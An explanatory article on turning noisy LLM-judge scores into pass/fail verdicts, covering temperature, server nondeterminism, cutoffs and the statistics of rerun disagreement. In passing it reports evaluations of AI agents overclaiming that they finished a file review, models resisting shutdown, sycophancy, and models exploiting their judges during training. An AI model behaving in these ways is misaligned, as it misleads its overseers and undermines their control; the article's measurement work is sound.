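# Turning Noisy LLM Judge Scores into Pass/Fail Verdicts: Does It Make Evaluations More Reproducible?

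## LLM judges, scores and pass/fail verdicts

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) prompted to grade text, usually text written by another language model. Researchers and companies use judges because human graders are slow and expensive. The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes three common set-ups, in which the judge scores a single response on a scale, picks the better of two responses, or compares a response with a reference answer. People who run evaluations often convert scores on a scale into a pass or fail before reporting the results.

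An LLM judge often gives the same text a different score the second time. Pass/fail verdicts are appealing partly because people hope they will stay the same even when the scores change. Whether they do depends on some details of how a score is converted into a verdict, and a made-up example shows most of them.

### One answer, from score to release

Suppose a pharmacy chain is testing a chatbot on 200 questions. In one, a customer who takes a blood thinner wants ibuprofen for a headache. The chatbot replies that the combination raises the risk of bleeding and that the customer should talk to a pharmacist, but it doesn't name a safer painkiller.

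The judge receives a prompt with the question, the reply and a rubric, a description of what each grade means. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives a sample prompt in which the judge writes out its reasoning and then ends with a whole-number rating from 1 to 10 on helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. The pharmacy's rubric might reserve 9 and 10 for accurate, complete replies, and 7 and 8 for accurate replies with a small gap. The judge returns a 7. The company's cutoff, the lowest passing score, is also 7, so the reply passes.

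If 180 of the 200 replies pass, the pass rate is 90%. The company's rule is to release the chatbot at 90% or more, so it ships.

Now the company runs the judge again on the same 200 replies. The only change is that the ibuprofen reply gets a 6, one point lower on the ten-point scale, so the reply fails, the pass rate drops to 89.5%, and the chatbot doesn't ship.

Replacing a score with a category that contains it is called coarsening, and it happens twice here. First, an item's score of 7, 8, 9 or 10 becomes "pass". Then the release rule turns any pass rate from 90% to 100% into "ship". Either step can hide a change completely. If the reply's score had gone from 10 to 8, its verdict would still have been "pass", and if 190 replies had passed the first time, losing one would not have changed the release decision. Either step can also let a tiny change reverse the outcome, as above. Some commercial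 tools put both thresholds on the same settings page. Maxim AI's *Pass-fail criteria for evaluators*, a release note for an evaluation product, describes a test where an entry passes if its clarity score is at least 0.8, and the whole test passes if 80% of the entries do.

### Three ways to get a verdict

The pharmacy applied a pass/fail cutoff to the score after the judge had given it. It could instead have asked the judge for "pass" or "fail" directly, or broken the task into a list of yes/no questions. These are different operations, though people tend to call them all "binary judging", and evidence about one doesn't automatically apply to another.

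Microsoft's *Agent evaluators*, the documentation for a set of ready-made judges, describes both scored and pass/fail judges. The Intent Resolution judge, which checks whether a chatbot understood what the user wanted, gives a score from 1 to 5, and the software converts it to pass or fail with a threshold, set at 3 by default. The Task Adherence judge outputs pass or fail directly. Anyone who keeps the scores can see how close an item came to the threshold or try another cutoff later, which isn't possible with only a pass/fail output. Some practitioners still prefer to ask for a verdict directly because they find it easier to define one boundary between pass and fail than ten grades. According to Microsoft's *Custom evaluators*, people who write their own judge can choose whole-number grades, a continuous score, or true/false.

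LLM judges can answer direct questions very consistently. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) studied AI agents that had left part of a file review undone. A judge decided whether each agent admitted the gap, failed to mention it, or claimed full coverage. The judge classified each of 774 transcripts eight times and chose the same category all eight times for 91.1% of them. This result is specific to this judge and question, and it provides little evidence about cutoffs because the judge chose categories directly instead of assigning scores.

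Another approach is to split the grading into separate criteria. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) graded the medical answers in Google's AI Overviews against a median of 12 criteria per answer, and sent the judge a separate request for each criterion. The method comes from HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark for medical conversations. The judge marks each criterion "met" or "not met". As *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains, each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points. An answer's score is the sum of the points for the criteria it meets, divided by the sum of the positive points available, and clipped to between 0 and 1.

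For the ibuprofen reply, a rubric might give 8 points for mentioning the bleeding risk, 5 for sending the customer to a pharmacist and 3 for naming a safer painkiller, and subtract 9 for telling the customer to stop the blood thinner. The reply earns 13 of 16 points, or 0.81. Adding up the yes/no verdicts has produced a graded score again, which the pharmacy could turn into another pass/fail verdict by setting a threshold.

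Other benchmarks combine the checks more strictly. *InclusionMed* (2026), which reports results on several medical benchmarks, gives partial credit on HealthBench Professional but counts a case in PhysicianBench as a success only if every checkpoint passes. Requiring every check to pass makes the result much more sensitive to noise. If a perfect answer has 12 checks, and each wrongly comes back "not met" 2% of the time, independently of the others, the answer fails in 1 − 0.98¹² of runs, or about one in five. With partial credit and equal points, one wrong check lowers its score by only a twelfth.

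### Reproducibility, reliability and validity

An evaluation can be reliable in at least three senses, and it can be unreliable in any one of them while being reliable in the others.

*Reproducibility* means getting the same result when the same evaluation is run again. *Reliability* is the share of the variation in results that reflects real differences between items. Gwet (2008), in *Intrarater Reliability*, an encyclopedia article on how consistently one rater scores the same subjects, writes it as

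$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_t^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}$$

where σ²ₜ is the variance between subjects and σ²_ε is the variance between repeated scores of the same subject. *Validity* is whether the result measures what it is said to measure.

Gwet gives an example in which only reproducibility fails. Ten people each had their cholesterol measured twice, and none got the same number both times. Yet differences between people account for 97.3% of the variation, so reliability is excellent, and nobody doubts that the test measures cholesterol. If a reading of 200 or more counts as high, nine of the ten people get the same verdict both times. The verdict changes only for the tenth, whose reading went from 186 to 200.

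Reliability can be zero even when every verdict is correct. If fifty replies all deserve a 9, the cutoff is 7, and the judge mostly gives 9 with an occasional 8 or 10, every reply passes in every run, as it should. But because the replies all deserve the same score, all the variation in the scores is noise, and reliability is zero. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, treats reliability as a precondition for validity. That is right for ranking the fifty replies, since the ranking would be pure luck, but the pass verdicts are still correct. Reliability depends on the items in the set as well as on the judge, so a low figure can just mean that the items are very alike.

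Validity can also fail on its own. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high. Similarly, a judge could always give long replies a 9 and short ones a 5, whether or not they are correct. Its scores would repeat perfectly and separate the items cleanly, but they would measure length instead of correctness.

### Repeating a verdict and repeating a pass rate

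If another reply had risen from 6 to 7 in the pharmacy's second run while the ibuprofen reply fell from 7 to 6, the pass rate would again have been 90% and the chatbot would again have shipped, even though two verdicts had changed.

Real evaluations show this on a larger scale. *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions whose answers are lists, had the same judge re-score the answers of three models five times each. The judge ran at a temperature of 0.7, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. For each model, the average score moved by at most 0.0017 between the five runs, but 10% to 14% of the 9,045 individual answers changed score at least once. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) found an even wider gap between overall and individual changes with a judge that compares two answers. An unchanged rerun moved the overall score by about one point but changed the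 outcome on 21.2% of prompts.

*ListQA* calls its metric highly reproducible, which is fair for the average because changes in opposite directions cancel out. A leaderboard needs only the average. But someone who uses the judge to decide which transcripts a human should read, or which examples go into a training set, needs the individual results to be reproducible. The word "reproducible" means very little unless it's clear whether it refers to the average or to individual results.

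### A cutoff in a safety evaluation

Bloom (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) is an open-source tool from Anthropic that measures how often a model shows some unwanted behavior, such as resisting shutdown or going along with a user's delusions. One model invents test scenarios and plays them out with the model under test, and a judge then scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behavior appears. The main metric is the "elicitation rate", the share of transcripts that score 7 or higher, so reaching that cutoff amounts to a fail. Anthropic says it often uses score thresholds to decide whether a behavior is "present or absent".

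The cutoff has some support. Gupta and colleagues labeled 40 transcripts by hand, and the scores from their chosen judge, Claude Opus 4.1, had a correlation of 0.86 with the human scores. Agreement was most consistent at the two ends of the scale, in the groups 1–3 and 7–10, and they argue that the ends matter most when the score only feeds a threshold. This is stronger support for the verdict on a transcript that scores 2 or 10 than on one that scores 6 or 7, at the border between groups. The meaning of a score also depends on the rubric. In Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, a later version of the tool, the bands are 1–2, 3–4, 5–7 and 8–10, which puts a 7 just below the top band.

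How much score variation the cutoff hides also depends on the judge. When Gupta and colleagues had several models score 50 transcripts five times each, the Claude models almost never changed their scores, while GPT-5's varied a lot. The published error bars can't isolate this judge noise, because they are based on three freshly generated sets of 100 transcripts and so also include variation from new scenarios and conversations. Bloom can also report the average score, which would at least distinguish a model whose transcripts mostly score 6 from one whose transcripts mostly score 1.

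Some of Microsoft's safety evaluators work similarly to Bloom. They rate the severity of violent, sexual, hateful or self-harm content from 0 to 7, pass anything at 3 or below by default, and summarize the results as a "defect rate".

### Does the cutoff remove the noise or hide it?

One of the two answers people give is that a cutoff removes noise, because the verdict discards small changes in the score. Two papers provide evidence for this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) ran a specialized grading model five times over the same items. Depending on the setup, only 4% to 36% of the items got exactly the same probability of passing each time. On a set of chemistry answers, though, only about 3% changed verdict in the two setups with published figures. *ProductWebBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI-built websites, replayed 15 combinations of task and model three times each.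 The scores varied more than its own target allowed, but all 15 verdicts stayed the same. The replays repeated the whole test, including building the site, so they were a harder check than rerunning only the judge, but 15 combinations is a small sample.

The other answer is that pass/fail verdicts hide the noise without removing it. In *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, Cole (2026) treats every verdict as an unreported score compared with a single cutoff. Scores can spread away from the cutoff or bunch up toward it without changing any verdict, as long as none crosses it. Cole is mainly concerned with models that learn to exploit a judge during training, but the point also applies to run-to-run noise. He recommends keeping at least three grades, such as "met", "partially met" and "not met".

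One small experiment shows that the effect of pass/fail verdicts on reproducibility can depend on the cutoff. *Evaluating AI Agents*, a post on a Microsoft blog (kaiqi, 2026), reports running the Intent Resolution judge 100 times on a single input. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the score was 3 in 40 runs and 4 in 60, so two runs picked at random would give different scores about 48% of the time (2 × 0.4 × 0.6). At Microsoft's default cutoff of 3, all 100 runs pass, so the verdicts always agree. At a cutoff of 4, 40 runs fail and 60 pass, so two random runs disagree on the verdict as often as on the score.

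## Why the same judge gives different scores to the same text

The judge in the Microsoft experiment sometimes gave the same input a 3 and sometimes a 4. A lot of variation like this comes from randomness deliberately built into how language models generate text, which users can often reduce. The servers that run the models also add variation, which is usually smaller, but most users can't see or control it.

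### How a model picks a score

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a number such as "7". At each step the model computes a number for every token in its vocabulary, the token's logit, which is higher the more likely the token is to come next. The software converts the logits into probabilities and draws a token at random according to them. Temperature is a number by which it divides the logits first:

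$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, $T$ is the temperature and $p_i$ is the probability of drawing that token. A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between logits, so the most likely tokens become even more likely. At a temperature of 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest logit, which is called greedy decoding.

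Suppose the pharmacy's judge is about to write its score for the ibuprofen reply. The only realistic scores are 6, 7 and 8, with logits of 2.00, 1.87 and 1.53. The cutoff is still 7.

| Temperature | Score 6 | Score 7 | Score 8 | Chance of a pass | Chance that two runs disagree on the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 35% | 25% | 60% | 48% |
| 0.5 | 46% | 36% | 18% | 54% | 50% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

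Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 makes the scores slightly more repeatable, since the chance that two runs give the same score rises from 35% to 37%. But it makes the verdicts slightly less repeatable, because the chance of a pass moves closer to one half. At temperature 0, the reply fails every time because the most likely single score is a 6, even though the combined chance of a 7 or an 8 is higher and the reply passes in 60% of runs at temperature 1.

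### Judges that reason first

The table covers only the last step. Many judges write out their reasoning before the score, and at any temperature above 0 every word of that reasoning is a random draw too. The probability of a score $s$ is then an average over all the reasoning $r$ that the judge might write:

$$P(s) = \sum_r P(r)\,P(s \mid r)$$

In one run, the judge might describe the missing painkiller recommendation as a small gap in an accurate reply, which leads almost automatically to a 7, a pass. In another, it might write that the customer still has a headache and nothing to take for it, which leads to a 6, a fail. If 60% of runs go the first way and 40% the second, and the verdict matches the reasoning 98% of the time, the reply passes in about 60% of runs. But in any single run, the verdict has a probability of 98% given the reasoning already written, so the item would look clear-cut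 to anyone who saw only that number.

*Same Input, Different Scores* (Lau, 2026) found scores that seem to come from different readings. Five models scored answers from a company's internal chatbot ten times each, rating relevance, accuracy and completeness from 0 to 1. The prompt asked for reasoning before each score. At temperature 1, Gemini-2.5-Flash gave a few answers an accuracy of 1 in some runs and 0 in others, but was consistent on most of the rest. A judge that was only unsure between neighboring grades would not jump from one end of the scale to the other.

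Another of Lau's examples shows how much a score can depend on how the judge interprets the question, though here the disagreement was between models. The Claude models scored one answer near zero for accuracy and relevance because it described business tools instead of the assistant's own capabilities. The GPT and Gemini models interpreted the question differently and rated the same answer highly.

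### What a lower temperature does in practice

Lower temperatures make most judges more consistent. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) ran a judge five times on each of 30 responses at each of three temperatures. The responses came from three known levels of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user. The standard deviation of a response's five scores averaged 1.01 at temperature 1, 0.59 at 0.5 and 0.07 at 0.

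However, the judge didn't get any better at telling the levels apart. The rank correlation between its average scores and the true levels was about 0.88 at all three temperatures. This comparison favors the high temperatures, because averaging five scores removes much of the noise. A single score at temperature 1 would probably have ranked the responses less well.

Lau's results depended much more on the model. At temperature 0, the variation in Gemini-2.5-Flash's scores nearly disappeared, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini also became steadier. The two Claude models, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, barely improved, and one model's completeness scores varied slightly more at 0 than at 1. With ten runs per setting, chance could explain that small increase, but it can't easily explain why the Claude models' scores kept varying at all.

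Completeness was the least stable criterion for most models, perhaps because it is the vaguest and a judge has to decide what a full answer would have contained. Lau also reports that judges sometimes departed from the required output format, which led the score-extraction software to record wrong or invalid scores, so a score can change between runs even if the judgment stays the same.

Some evaluations never set the temperature. *Necessary but Not Sufficient* (Tamba, 2026) examined aisev, an open-source safety evaluation tool from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The tool called its LLM judge without specifying a temperature or a seed (a number that fixes the sequence of random draws), so the provider silently applied its default temperature of 1.0. Items near the pass/fail boundary then changed verdict between identical runs, and for the worst of them disagreement reached about 50% over 20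 runs, roughly what random verdicts would produce.

Setting the temperature to 0 made verdicts more consistent, but some still changed. Tamba made 690 calls to two providers, using three tiers of model and five sampling configurations. Even with greedy decoding, which restricts the model to its most likely token, one or two of seven borderline items changed verdict, when all seven should have repeated. Because every item was borderline, this result doesn't estimate how often verdicts change across a whole safety evaluation.

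### Why temperature 0 doesn't always repeat

Greedy decoding removes the random draw, so two runs can differ only if the logits themselves differ. They do, very slightly, because computers round.

A computer keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, (1230 + 4) + 4 comes to 1230, because each 4 is lost to rounding. But 1230 + (4 + 4) is 1238, which rounds to 1240. A logit is the result of many sums like these.

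*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (He and Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) argues that the order varies mainly because a server processes requests from many users together in batches. For speed, its software divides up the sums differently depending on the size of the batch. The pharmacy's judge can therefore compute slightly different logits on a busy afternoon than on a quiet night, even though its own request is identical. A popular explanation is that a graphics chip does many calculations at once and they finish in an unpredictable sequence. The paper argues that this is mostly wrong, because the same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on the same chip, gives exactly the same result each time.

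Thinking Machines asked a large Qwen model to describe the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0, and the model produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the team replaced the arithmetic routines with "batch-invariant" ones, which add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the default software took 26 seconds and the improved batch-invariant version took 42.

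A tiny change in a logit matters only where two tokens are almost tied. This is easy to see from the formula. At temperature 1, if rounding shifts one token's logit by a small amount $\delta$, its probability $p$ changes by about

$$\Delta p \approx p(1-p)\,\delta$$

which is 0.25δ when the probability is one half, but only about 0.01δ when it is 99%. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the effect on several kinds of chip and found the same pattern: negligible changes for probabilities near 0 or 1, and significant ones between 0.2 and 0.8. At temperature 0 the shift has no effect on the output at all unless it reverses the order of the top two tokens.

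A judge that writes several hundred words of reasoning before its score has hundreds of places where a rounding difference can change the next token, while a judge that answers with a single token has only one. Yuan and colleagues (2025) report in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that small rounding differences early in a reasoning model's output can lead to entirely different chains of thought, even with greedy decoding, and can change the model's accuracy. In *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments*, Atil and colleagues ran five hosted models ten times on eight tasks with settings that should have been deterministic, and found that accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs.

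Text can vary between runs without changing the result. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote between 6 and 11 versions of the same program per experiment at temperature 0. The versions differed in things like comments and variable names, but all were correct. A judge can likewise reword its reasoning from run to run and still reach the same verdict, so most evaluations don't need identical text.

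*Safer or Luckier?* (2025), a study of LLMs as safety evaluators, suggests that a changed verdict at temperature 0 may not be a defect. The judges in that study chose between two responses. By its reasoning, if a little rounding noise reverses the choice, the judge must have found the two about equally safe, and the reversal reflects that. This is reasonable for comparisons, where a tie is a sensible answer. It applies less well to the pharmacy, whose release rule has no category for replies that are about equally likely to pass and fail. The paper advises repeating the runs and averaging.

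Batch-invariant routines have become easier to use since 2025, and vLLM, a popular open-source program for running language models, now has a setting that turns them on. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* page still labels the feature beta and says it may slow the model down, but it supports NVIDIA, AMD and Intel hardware and lists dozens of tested models, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. In vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch*, a training run that kept training and sampling identical to the last bit took 2.4 times as long as an ordinary one, partly because it went without some other speed-ups. Only someone who runs the model can turn the setting on, so customers of a hosted judge have to accept whatever arithmetic the provider uses.

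### Different hosts and changing models

A hosted judge can also give different scores because requests for the same model may run on different computers. Services such as OpenRouter forward each request to one of several companies that host the model. Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026), in *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, used OpenRouter to classify the ideology of sentences from British party manifestos. They tested eight models across 33 hosts and classified each sentence 100 times.

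Depending on the model, between 26% and 92% of sentences kept the same label in all 100 calls. This is a demanding test, because a sentence that gets an unusual label in just 1% of calls has only about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of passing it. A sentence that failed may therefore still have received the same label in nearly every call, but a researcher who repeats the classification should expect some labels to change.

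Routing explains only part of the variation. For five of the eight models, most of it occurred between calls to the same host, so using a single host would have left most of it in place. On the researchers' own hardware, the same task was perfectly reproducible at temperature 0.

Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, looked more closely at how consistent a judge is under a fixed model name. Their study was preregistered, meaning they set their pass marks before collecting the data. A judge at temperature 0 ranked ten candidate solutions to arithmetic problems, and the next day the researchers sent the same 100 requests again, byte for byte. They required 99 rankings to match, but only 78 did.

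A ranking of ten candidates changes much more easily than a pass/fail verdict on one, because swapping any two neighbors counts as a mismatch. The top candidate stayed the same in 95 of the 100 cases, and about 98.6% of candidate pairs stayed in the same order. An earlier part of the study shows how categories can magnify tiny differences. The judge's estimated probability that a solution was correct typically moved by less than 0.01 on a repeat, but the candidates' probabilities were so close together that the rankings before and after had a median correlation of only 0.40.

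Zhu and Zhang tested whether an overnight change by the provider could explain the 22 mismatches by sending the requests five times a day on two days. Waiting overnight made almost no difference, with median agreement of 80.5% between runs on the same day and 80.0% between runs on different days. A second round over five days gave almost the same result, although one day was noticeably less stable than the others, without warning. Three other providers had the same problem, and median same-day agreement across all four ranged from 74% to 88%.

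Providers sometimes change the model or set-up behind a model name. An undated name, such as one for the "latest" version, can point to a new model without warning. A dated name usually fixes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, but the provider can still change the software and hardware around them. Some providers return a "fingerprint" with each response to identify the set-up, but it is little help. OpenAI returned 19 different fingerprints in one day, and runs with matching fingerprints agreed no more often than runs with different ones. DeepSeek's fingerprint never changed, yet only about 88% of its rankings matched.

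Running your own judge may not solve the problem either. In the same study, on a private server with vLLM's batch-invariant setting turned on, 98.7% of well-formed rankings matched while the server was quiet. With eight other streams of requests running, the figure fell to 89.3%, about as low as on the commercial services. This test covered one model on one type of graphics card, with an early version of the feature, and Higton and colleagues got perfect repetition on their own machines. Possibly their task was easier to repeat, or their servers were less busy. It seems wise to test a private judge under its normal load before promising that its verdicts will repeat.

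### Judges without a temperature setting

Many of the newest models no longer allow temperature 0. Tamba notes that Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 no longer have the setting. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave temperature out, and some values produce an error. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* page says that temperature for that earlier model must be 1.0 or unset on Amazon's cloud.

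Other services accept the temperature setting but ignore it, without an error message to make the problem obvious. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* says that a request with a temperature will succeed but the temperature will have no effect. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), which gave language models a graduate economics exam, set the temperature to 0 on every call. OpenAI's reasoning models don't support the setting, but OpenRouter accepted the requests anyway, and the setting had no effect. DeepSeek's documentation for its reasoning model also says that setting the temperature does nothing and triggers no error. Evaluators can therefore honestly report "temperature 0" for a judge that was sampling at its default.

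Users can still change Gemini 3's temperature, but Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* strongly recommends leaving it at 1.0 because lower values may cause looping or worse performance. Setting it to 0 to make scores more repeatable might therefore make the model a worse judge.

Reasoning often prevents a team from setting a judge's temperature to 0. According to a table that users compiled on OpenAI's forum, in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, GPT-5.2 accepts a temperature only when its reasoning is switched off. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* says that model's reasoning is always on, so it can't be switched off to set a temperature. A team that insists on temperature 0 may have to choose an older or less capable judge.

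### What a repeated score leaves out

If temperature 0 worked perfectly, the ibuprofen reply would get a 6 in every run, and the pharmacy would see a rerun disagreement of zero. It couldn't tell from these runs that the same judge passes the reply 60% of the time at temperature 1.

Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024), in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, call this "fixed randomness". Fixing the settings can make an output repeat, but the output is still only one of those the model could have produced. For example, vLLM's batch-invariant mode can repeat an output at a temperature of 0.7 as long as the seed stays the same. The pharmacy could run its judge with seed 42 every time and always get the same pass rate, but that wouldn't prove there was no uncertainty in the judge's scores, because seed 43 might give a different rate.

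At temperature 0, the judge picks the most likely token at each step instead of a random one. The verdict this produces isn't necessarily the judge's most typical one. In the table, the most likely score was a fail, even though the most likely verdict was a pass. The same can happen with reasoning, when the most likely opening sentence leads to a verdict that most other openings would not.

If the pharmacy had 100 replies just like this one, all 100 would fail at temperature 0 and about 60 would pass at temperature 1. Rerunning the judge at temperature 0 would never reveal this difference. Real sets of items are more mixed, and errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Lau found that average scores were broadly similar at the two temperatures, which suggests that temperature often has little effect on an overall average, though not necessarily on the score of a single borderline reply.

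Temperature 0 is still useful for tracking down a bug or checking that someone else's pipeline works as described, where the aim is to repeat a particular output. The pharmacy would have to let the judge's scores vary and score the reply several times to find out how close it is to the cutoff. But if the judge answers without reasoning first and the provider reveals token probabilities, a single call can show the spread of scores.

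## What a cutoff does to a noisy score

By scoring each reply several times, the pharmacy can learn how much its judge's scores vary. How much the verdicts vary also depends on the cutoff. The usual argument that a cutoff makes results repeat goes like this:

1. A judge's score for an item varies between runs.
2. For most items, that variation stays on one side of the cutoff.
3. The verdict depends only on which side of the cutoff the score is on.
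4. Therefore, verdicts repeat more often than scores.

A verdict records only which side of the cutoff a score falls on. Two identical scores always give the same verdict, so verdicts repeat at least as often as scores, but not necessarily more often. In the Microsoft experiment, the judge gave only 3s and 4s, so a cutoff of 4 made the verdicts disagree exactly as often as the scores. The argument that a cutoff improves reproducibility therefore holds only if most of the variation in scores stays on one side of the cutoff, which depends on the items as much as on the judge.

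### How often one item changes verdict

Suppose the judge's scores for a reply follow a bell curve with average $m$ and standard deviation $s$, and the cutoff is $c$. The reply passes with probability

$$p = \Phi\left(\frac{m-c}{s}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point $z$ standard deviations above its center. $\Phi(0)$ is 50%, for example, and $\Phi(1)$ is about 84%.

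The pharmacy's judge gives only whole numbers, but we can treat each one as a rounded underlying score. An underlying score of 6.5 or higher rounds to at least 7 and passes, so the effective cutoff is 6.5. Exam statisticians have the same problem, and one of the formulas that Wolkowitz and Smith (2024) compare in *A Practical Comparison of Decision Consistency Estimates* also subtracts half a point from the cutoff.

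Two runs can disagree in two ways, pass then fail or fail then pass, and each has probability $p(1-p)$. So

$$P(\text{disagree}) = 2p(1-p)$$

The table shows the result for a judge with a standard deviation of 0.6 points.

| Average score | Distance from 6.5, in standard deviations | Chance of a pass | Chance that two runs give different scores | Chance that two runs give different verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
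| 6.5 | 0 | 50% | 59% | 50% |
| 7.1 | 1 | 84% | 57% | 27% |
| 7.7 | 2 | 98% | 58% | 4.4% |
| 8.3 | 3 | 99.9% | 58% | 0.3% |

The scores are about equally unstable in every row, but the verdicts go from random to almost perfectly repeatable within two points of the scale. A cutoff works very well for a reply that averages 8.3 but barely helps for one that averages exactly 6.5. A less noisy judge wouldn't help in the second case, because the chance of a pass stays at 50% however small the noise is.

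### How often a whole set changes

The share of items whose verdict differs between two runs, the rerun disagreement, is the average of $2p(1-p)$ over all the items. There is a shortcut for estimating it. Two runs disagree on an item only if the cutoff lies between its two scores. Two random draws from the same bell curve are on average $2s/\sqrt{\pi}$ apart, or about $1.13s$, which is 0.68 points for this judge. If the items' averages are spread evenly around the cutoff, with a share $g$ of all items per point of the scale, then the cutoff falls inside the gap for about $g$ times 0.68 of them. In general,

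$$\text{rerun disagreement} \approx \int 2p(1-p)\,g\,dm = \frac{2}{\sqrt{\pi}}\,s\,g \approx 1.13\,s\,g$$

Suppose 40 of an early chatbot version's 200 replies have average scores between 6 and 7. The density at the cutoff is then 0.2 per point, and rerun disagreement is about 1.13 × 0.6 × 0.2, or 13.5%, so about 27 replies get a different verdict the second time. After some improvements, only 4 of the 200 replies average between 6 and 7, so the density is 0.02 and disagreement falls to about 1.4%, or 3 replies. The judge, its noise and the cutoff haven't changed, so a company that measured rerun disagreement on one chatbot can't assume the figure will hold for the next.

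Wolkowitz and Smith give enough detail about a real licensing exam to test the approximation. The exam had 80 scored questions and 1,509 candidates, and the standard deviation of the noise was 3.64 points. About 5.6% of the candidates got each score near 61. With a cutoff of 61, the approximation predicts that 23% of all candidates would get a different result if they could retake the exam without remembering it. The far more elaborate method that exam statisticians most often use estimates 24%. With a cutoff of 68, where fewer candidates scored, the approximation predicts 8% and the standard method estimates 7.5%.

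### Where the approximation fails

The bell curve is the most doubtful assumption. It fails when a judge switches between two readings of an answer, as one of Lau's judges seemed to do. A reply that gets a 9 in 80% of runs and a 3 in the rest averages 7.8. For the judge in the table, a bell curve with that average would give a disagreement of about 3%. The actual disagreement is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%, for every cutoff from 4 to 9. The formula $2p(1-p)$ is still correct as long as $p$ is the actual share of runs that pass, but the average's distance from the cutoff is a poor guide to $p$.

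The approximation also uses one value of $s$ for every item. If noise varies between items, the result depends on the noise of those near the cutoff. Those could easily be the noisiest, since a reply is often mediocre because it's hard to say whether it answers the question. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had GPT-4o-mini compare each pair of answers 50 times. On average, 13.3% of runs disagreed with the most common verdict, but the median was only 4%. A minority of questions therefore caused most of the instability, and a typical question is a poor guide to them. This pattern doesn't prove that the noise itself was uneven, because verdicts would change more often anyway on questions with nearly equal answers.

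Items may also be spread unevenly near the cutoff. LLM judges tend to favor a few grades, and some barely use the middle of the scale. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) used the relative probability of "yes" and "no" as a score, but two of its models, Gemma and Llama, gave scores too close to the extremes to support a tuned threshold, so the study used whichever answer was more likely. A cutoff hardly coarsens scores like these, because the model has in effect already given a verdict. When scores pile up right at the cutoff, estimates of consistency can depend on the method used. Wolkowitz and Smith tested three methods on a simulated exam where the most common score was 30 out of 31, and the estimates of consistency at a cutoff of 30 ranged from 74% to 84%.

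Finally, $s$ has to be measured from real, independent reruns. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, couldn't rule out that the cloud service sometimes returned a stored response instead of running the judge again, which would make a judge look steadier than it is. Exam statisticians usually estimate noise from a single sitting, because people remember the questions, but this method doesn't work for judges. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short answers against lists of ten points, with five needed to pass. The standard exam method estimated that 81% of the judge's verdicts were accurate, when the true figure was 93%. Even for a perfect grader, it estimated only 78%. The method treats the ten points as a sample from a longer list and counts the variation from sampling them as error, so most of the error it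 measured had nothing to do with the judge.

### Why the pass rate hardly moves

In a set of 500 items with a rerun disagreement of 20%, about 100 verdicts change between two runs. That sounds as if it should ruin the pass rate, but most of the changes cancel out. If the items vary independently, the variance of the number of passes is the sum of $p(1-p)$ over all items, which is half the expected number of disagreements. Dividing by the number of items $N$ gives the standard deviation of the pass rate for a rerun disagreement of $d$:

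$$\text{SD}(\text{pass rate}) = \sqrt{\frac{d}{2N}}$$

With $d$ = 0.2 and $N$ = 500, the standard deviation of the pass rate due to judge noise is only about 1.4 percentage points. For the difference between two runs, it is about 2 points, because both runs are noisy.

Real results fit this well. Between two of Yorke's unchanged runs, 105 prompts changed outcome, 56 toward one model and 49 toward the other. The net change was 7, and about 10 would be typical if each change were a coin toss. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, a single verdict differed from the majority of eight about 2.3% of the time. For 774 transcripts, this implies a standard deviation of at most half a percentage point in the share in any one category. In the study, drawing one of the eight verdicts at random for each transcript moved the main rates by less than a percentage point.

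A pass rate that stays steady across repeated runs could still change a lot with different items. Ayyagari used several judges to rank ten models on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 prompts. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, two runs disagreed on about 5% of individual comparisons. Even if the judge had been perfectly repeatable, 6 of the 9 gaps between neighboring models would have been too small to trust, because a different sample of prompts could have reversed them. The count was still 6 after accounting for the judge's noise.

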